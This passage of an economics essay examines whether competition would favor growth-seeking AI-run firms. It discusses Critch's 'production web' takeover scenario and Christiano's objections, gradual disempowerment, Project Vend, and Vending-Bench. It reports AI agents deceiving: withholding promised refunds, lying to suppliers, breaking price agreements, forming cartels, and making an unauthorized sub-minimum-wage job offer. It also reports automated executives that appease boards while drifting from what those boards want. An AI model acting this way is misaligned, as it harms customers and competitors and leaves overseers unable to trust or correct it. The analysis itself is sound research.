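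A weaker rule might be enough in Ely and Szentes's economy if firms can scrap surplus machines for free. Ely and Szentes say in a footnote that free disposal would not change their results qualitatively, but it would slow the decline. In the numerical example, if every machine made 1.1 copies and firms kept only as many as they could run without a loss, consumption would still be 0.90. It would fall to 0.34 once every machine made 2 copies, and approach zero as the number approached 4. Consumption would get that low only after a long series of variants had taken over, each making more copies than the last.

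Such a series can continue if buyers judge each machine by what is normal at the time, because the standard rises as variants spread. A regulator could instead permanently fix the highest acceptable reading at 1.1 and make firms destroy any machines above it. If the likelihood of a measurement error falls steadily to zero at an error of 0.1, software that makes about 1.01 copies would be the most successful. Variants that make more copies would lose more of them to the regulator than they gained. Consumers would lose about 1 percent of their consumption instead of all of it.

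*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that before regulators can control the replication of AI systems, they need a reproducible way to decide when a system is evolvable enough to justify that control. Counting copies would be a natural start, but regulators would need access to every place where the software can run.

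## Firms run by AI

In Ely and Szentes's model, people run the firms, and only the software in the machines expands too far. In an AI-run firm, software also sets prices, hires staff and decides how much profit to reinvest. There is still little evidence on whether competition would push such firms towards growth, because existing AI-run businesses are small shops.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described how firms run by AI might take over. In his story, technology companies sell software that manages a business so well that managers automate most of their own jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web"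 that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

Critch loosely describes each company's objective as "maximizing production" in its industry. The true objective is a vast set of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices when the software was new. Goods become plentiful and cheap, so it is hard to bring an antitrust case, which usually depends on harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Eventually the companies don't need to appease anyone, and they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

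Critch tells three versions of the story. Management jobs disappear first in one and engineering jobs in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on their spending. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Competitive pressure to produce leads all three versions to the same ending. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there if one member wanders off or someone else takes the lead.

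The companies in the web are growth-seeking firms, since they keep expanding after this stops benefiting their owners. The story therefore needs a reason for competition to favor them over equally automated profit maximizers.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought competition would not favor firms that value production for its own sake. Suppose a company's AI systems are aligned with its shareholders, meaning that they try to do what the shareholders want. The company would be as automated and efficient as its rivals, join the same trade network and make the same investments. The only difference would be that its shareholders could take the proceeds when they wanted them. Competition rewards a firm for producing, whether it values production for its own sake or for the profit. If a company did come to value production itself, Christiano thought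 the most likely cause was that somebody had failed to align its AI systems.

He also asked why these companies would help each other produce more. The winners in Critch's story get ahead by making money. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese competitor for free would lose ground to one that sold them at the highest price it could get. Competition between the companies should therefore favor those that maximize their own profit rather than the total output of the web.

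An aligned company has one disadvantage, because its shareholders will want to spend some of the profit. Christiano argued that this hardly matters. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99 percent of their income and he saved 95 percent, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income saved, the fall is smaller, about 31 percent.

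The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose two firms start at the same size and earn the same return, r. One reinvests all its profit, while the other pays a fraction p to owners who spend it. After t years, the first firm has grown by a factor of e^(rt) and is e^(prt) times as large as the second. It is therefore twice as large once it has grown by this factor:

growth needed = 2^(1/p)

| Share of profit that owners spend | Growth of the other firm before it is twice as large |
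|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold |
| 10% | About 1,000-fold |
| 5% | About 1 million-fold |
| 1% | About 10³⁰-fold |

Christiano's point is strong for very rich owners, because they spend only a small part of their profit. It is weaker for a company whose owners live on its dividends. The table also assumes that both firms earn the same return, which Critch disputes in his answer.

### Critch's answer

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that boards would give some of it up for speed. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first checks its decisions regularly with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer, even after it warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the rest would stop. Critch saw this as a failure to bargain, which aligning any one company's software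 better would not solve.

The table also shows that this argument depends on how much supervision reduces profit. If supervision costs a company 5 percent of its profit, it slows growth as much as a 5 percent payout does, and an unsupervised rival would have to grow a million-fold to become twice the company's size. If supervision slowed decisions enough to cost half the profit, the rival would have to grow only four-fold. Christiano and Critch disagreed about which case is closer to the truth, but neither had measurements. The cost may also differ greatly between a company that opens a mine once in twenty years and a trading firm that makes thousands of deals a second.

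Critch also warned that small imperfections can compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. But this happens only if the losses accumulate and nobody reverses them. A board that restored the company's objective once a year would prevent most of the decline, much as firms could stop slow-spreading machine software by occasionally reinstalling the original.

His other argument was that companies with simple aims can cooperate more easily than their human owners, who want many things. He suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. However, two profit maximizers would sign the same agreement. If each sells the other a part at a high markup, dropping the markup may let both sell more finished products and earn more. The example shows that firms benefit from negotiating well, but not that they benefit from valuing production.

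Christiano saw an automated chief executive that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants as a textbook case of misaligned AI. Critch agreed that it would be imperfectly aligned, but thought boards would tolerate it because of competition. Christiano seems to be right that competition alone doesn't favor firms that pursue production over firms that pursue profit. Critch's story is more plausible if boards can't tell the pursuit of production from the pursuit of profit, as buyers can't when machine software is opaque.

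### When companies no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader claim about economies, cultures and states. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the institutions also serve people because they depend on human work, and that this dependence may matter more. For example, companies make coffee for people who can pay for it, and most of those people can pay because some other company needs their work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP.

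If AI did the work instead, wages would no longer give people this influence. Firms would have strong reasons to switch, because AI systems can work without rest, cost little to copy and are exempt from minimum wages and payroll taxes. Firms that insisted on close human supervision would lose to those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy could keep growing while less and less of it served people. Almost all economic activity might eventually go into projects, such as vast computing centers, that serve goals of no interest to humans.

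*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, replies that companies would still have shareholders. It accepts that people would lose their wages, but argues that if AI systems earned none either, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition would not force these owners to give up their shares, since an owner could let AI run her company without supervision and still collect the profit. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that.

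Most people own little capital, so they could still lose nearly all their influence to the few who own a lot. The notes consider this a serious risk, but classify it as concentration of human power. They rate scenarios where everyone loses power despite aligned AI as ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that competition must take capital away from people, but it is less reassuring about growth-seeking firms. An owner who never supervises her company gets the profit only if the software running it pays it out. Birch's shareholders owned the whole company, and its managers still wasted $60 million a year.

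The notes also include a stronger version of the opposing case, in which about twenty AI developers compete and some people refuse to use AI that isn't truthful. These people have good judgment about AI, but they launch fewer AI companies, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. Like tile maker A, they fall behind because they turn down investments that others accept.

### Companies that can be copied whole

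Gwern Branwen, an essayist, asked why an exceptional corporation doesn't clone itself and take over every market. He answered that corporations consist of people, who cannot be copied. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that this limit would disappear if AI did all the work. A company could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team known to work well together. It could use the same chief executive in place of 30,000 middle managers, and copies could pass on what they learned without years of training. Patel gives the essay only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

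Exact copying would strengthen selection because more of an advantage would survive each copy. Suppose a company's best branch earns 5 percentage points more than the average branch, with 3 points due to how it is run and 2 due to luck and location. If the human staff of a new branch learn a third of its methods, the new branch gains 1 point. A branch that copies the new one equally well gains only a third of a point. Exact copies of an AI-run branch would gain all 3 points every time, but not the 2 points from luck and location.

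In company records, a lead in profitability usually fades before the more profitable firm can take over. If copying preserved the lead, that firm would eventually win, possibly much sooner than in the 120-year race. With annual returns of 100 and 80 percent instead of 10 and 8, it would hold half of the capital after 21 years.

But exact copying would also preserve the firm's objective. A manager who imitates a growth-seeking rival may adopt its methods without its goal of growth, whereas an exact copy would have both. If the most capable AI-run firm happened to be growth-seeking, its objective could spread along with its abilities, even if pursuing growth slightly reduced profit.

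Copying can also weaken selection. By Fisher's principle, selection is faster when firms differ more. If thousands of companies rented the same few AI models, they would all have nearly the same objectives, so competition would do little to favor some objectives over others. The objectives developers had trained into the models would then matter more than which companies won.

Patel does not expect a single company to take over everything. A very large company plans internally instead of buying and selling, and without outside prices its plans may stop matching what customers want. Profits and losses would still have to correct it. In a footnote, he warns that AI managers would know everything about the company while outside shareholders would know roughly nothing. Copying might solve the conflict of interest between managers and staff but worsen the conflict between managers and owners.

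### Shops run by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The agent, Claudius, was a version of Anthropic's language model Claude. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes its instructions, which told it to generate profits, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and advised against very large orders.

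Claudius lost money. The Decoder reported that it did some parts of the job well, such as finding suppliers of Dutch specialty foods. But Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

In a second phase, newer models ran the shop with better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop rarely had a losing week anymore. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, who urged Claudius to "Build the empire" and set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000.

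The agent's decisions don't fit the growth-seeking tone of those words. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and neither refunds nor credits brought in sales or profit. Anthropic suspects that the agents' training to be helpful made them run the business like a friend who wants to be nice. They were less like Jensen's empire builders than like the protected managers who avoided conflict with their employees.

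The shop did expand, with a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, but Anthropic made that decision because employees in other offices felt left out. These businesses were also tiny. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company's seven vending machines had sold a little over $14,000 of goods in total.

Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. In April 2026, it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent named Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that Luna handled hiring, inventory, prices and suppliers, while human attendants served customers and stocked the shelves.

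Luna placed some large, unnecessary orders, and so did Mona, the agent in charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. These purchases could hardly have increased sales, so they look like mistakes rather than the overbuying of an agent that wants its firm to be large. Such mistakes would put a firm at a competitive disadvantage whatever its agent was trying to achieve.

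### Vending machines in simulation

Simulations let researchers compare many models under the same conditions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an AI agent runs a vending machine business, ordering from simulated suppliers by email and using a second agent to fill the machine, collect cash and set prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. Each model starts each of five runs with $500, and its score is its average final balance. The first three scores in the table come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* and the last from TechFeed.

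| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | February | $3,591 |
| Google's Gemini 3 | February | $5,478 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | February | $8,017 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 |

The better models tried hard to make money, sometimes at customers' expense. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then withheld it because "every dollar matters," a sharp contrast with Claudius. This behavior did not increase steadily with each new model. Andon Labs (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 was better aligned than its recent predecessors but did much worse on the test than Opus 4.7.

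In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade and pay each other. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) credits Opus 5 with $11,182, which seems to be its score from playing alone.)

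Sol and its two rivals were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. In a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. If the three had split sales of 300 bottles equally at the agreed price, each would have earned $65. If the one-cent cut had won Sol every sale, it would have earned $192. A short-sighted profit maximizer would have made the same cut, so the cut doesn't show that Sol was trying to grow.

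Price-fixing also suggests that a firm is seeking profit, since firms that fix prices usually give up sales to protect their margins. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, which would give it power over the competitor's prices. This is the closest of these examples to empire-building, but Fable 5 described this plan too as a way to make a profit.

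Ruthless tactics were not always the most successful. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman was praising his own company's model, but the results came from Andon Labs.

None of these scores can distinguish a profit maximizer from a growth-seeking firm, because the agents pay nothing to owners and both types would try to finish with as much cash as possible. Opus 5 turned $500 into more than $11,000 in a year. With returns like that, a profit maximizer would also reinvest nearly everything until it ran out of good uses for the money.

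*AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with 20 machines, $40,000 and 180 days, doesn't reward an agent for stockpiling. Its score counts unexpired stock at cost, so buying stock is not in itself a gain, a point included in its instructions. An agent that fills its warehouse also pays rent on the space. But this test doesn't include payouts either.

Such tests would be more informative if the agent could pay cash to an owner who earns 10 percent elsewhere, and were then offered an extra machine that costs $1,000 and earns $50 a year forever. A profit maximizer would pay the $1,000 to the owner, while a growth-seeking agent would buy the machine. Repeating the offer with different returns on the machine would show how much profit the agent was willing to give up for size.

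### What would help or hinder an expansionist AI-run firm

| Condition | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owners with little knowledge or control | Helps | Mixed in human-run companies, untested in AI-run ones |
| No payouts | Helps if the firm's return is close to its rivals' | Arithmetic, but no AI-run example |
| Easy access to capital | Helps | A few sponsored trials |
| Exact copying | Helps if the firm being copied is already expansionist | Models and small simulations |
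| Lenders | Hinder, especially new firms | Human-run companies only |
| Paying customers | Hinder | Losses in Project Vend |
| Scarce power and chips | Can help or hinder | None from AI-run firms |
| Law | Hinders while people remain legally responsible | Anecdotes from the trials |

Sponsors have so far funded AI-run shops for research rather than financial return. Claudius, for example, got a London branch before it could reliably profit from its most popular products. Ordinary investors would be less willing to fund such shops, unless they overestimated future profits. Lenders can refuse a new AI-run firm that has no profits to repay them from, but they have less reason to refuse an established, profitable company that puts AI in charge.

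Paying customers limit a firm only while it needs their money. Claudius could not have kept selling tungsten at a loss without Anthropic's support. In Critch's production web, companies avoid this limit by selling to each other, but each must still find the others' goods worth buying. A steelmaker and a robot maker that trade only with each other can both grow if steel and robots help them produce more of both. If their trades waste resources, they will shrink even if they aim to grow.

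A shortage of electricity or chips can favor the firm that cares least about profit. Suppose any firm can earn $1 million from a year's supply of one megawatt, before paying for the electricity. A profit maximizer will pay up to $1 million for it. A growth-seeking firm with $10 million of profit from other business can bid $1.2 million each for 50 megawatts, leaving none of that power for its rivals. It loses $200,000 on each megawatt, so it can do this again next year only if its other business earns another $10 million. Scarcity therefore restrains a firm without surplus profit, but may help a rich one crowd out better-run competitors.

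The law currently applies to AI-run businesses through the people and companies behind them. Luna chose two full-time employees for Andon Market, but Fortune (2026) reports that their legal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until an employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius and Seymour Cash were also ready to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January, until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. In both cases, a person who knew the rules happened to be reading the messages. A company that removed human supervision to move faster would have to build those checks into its software or leave the authorities to find violations afterwards.
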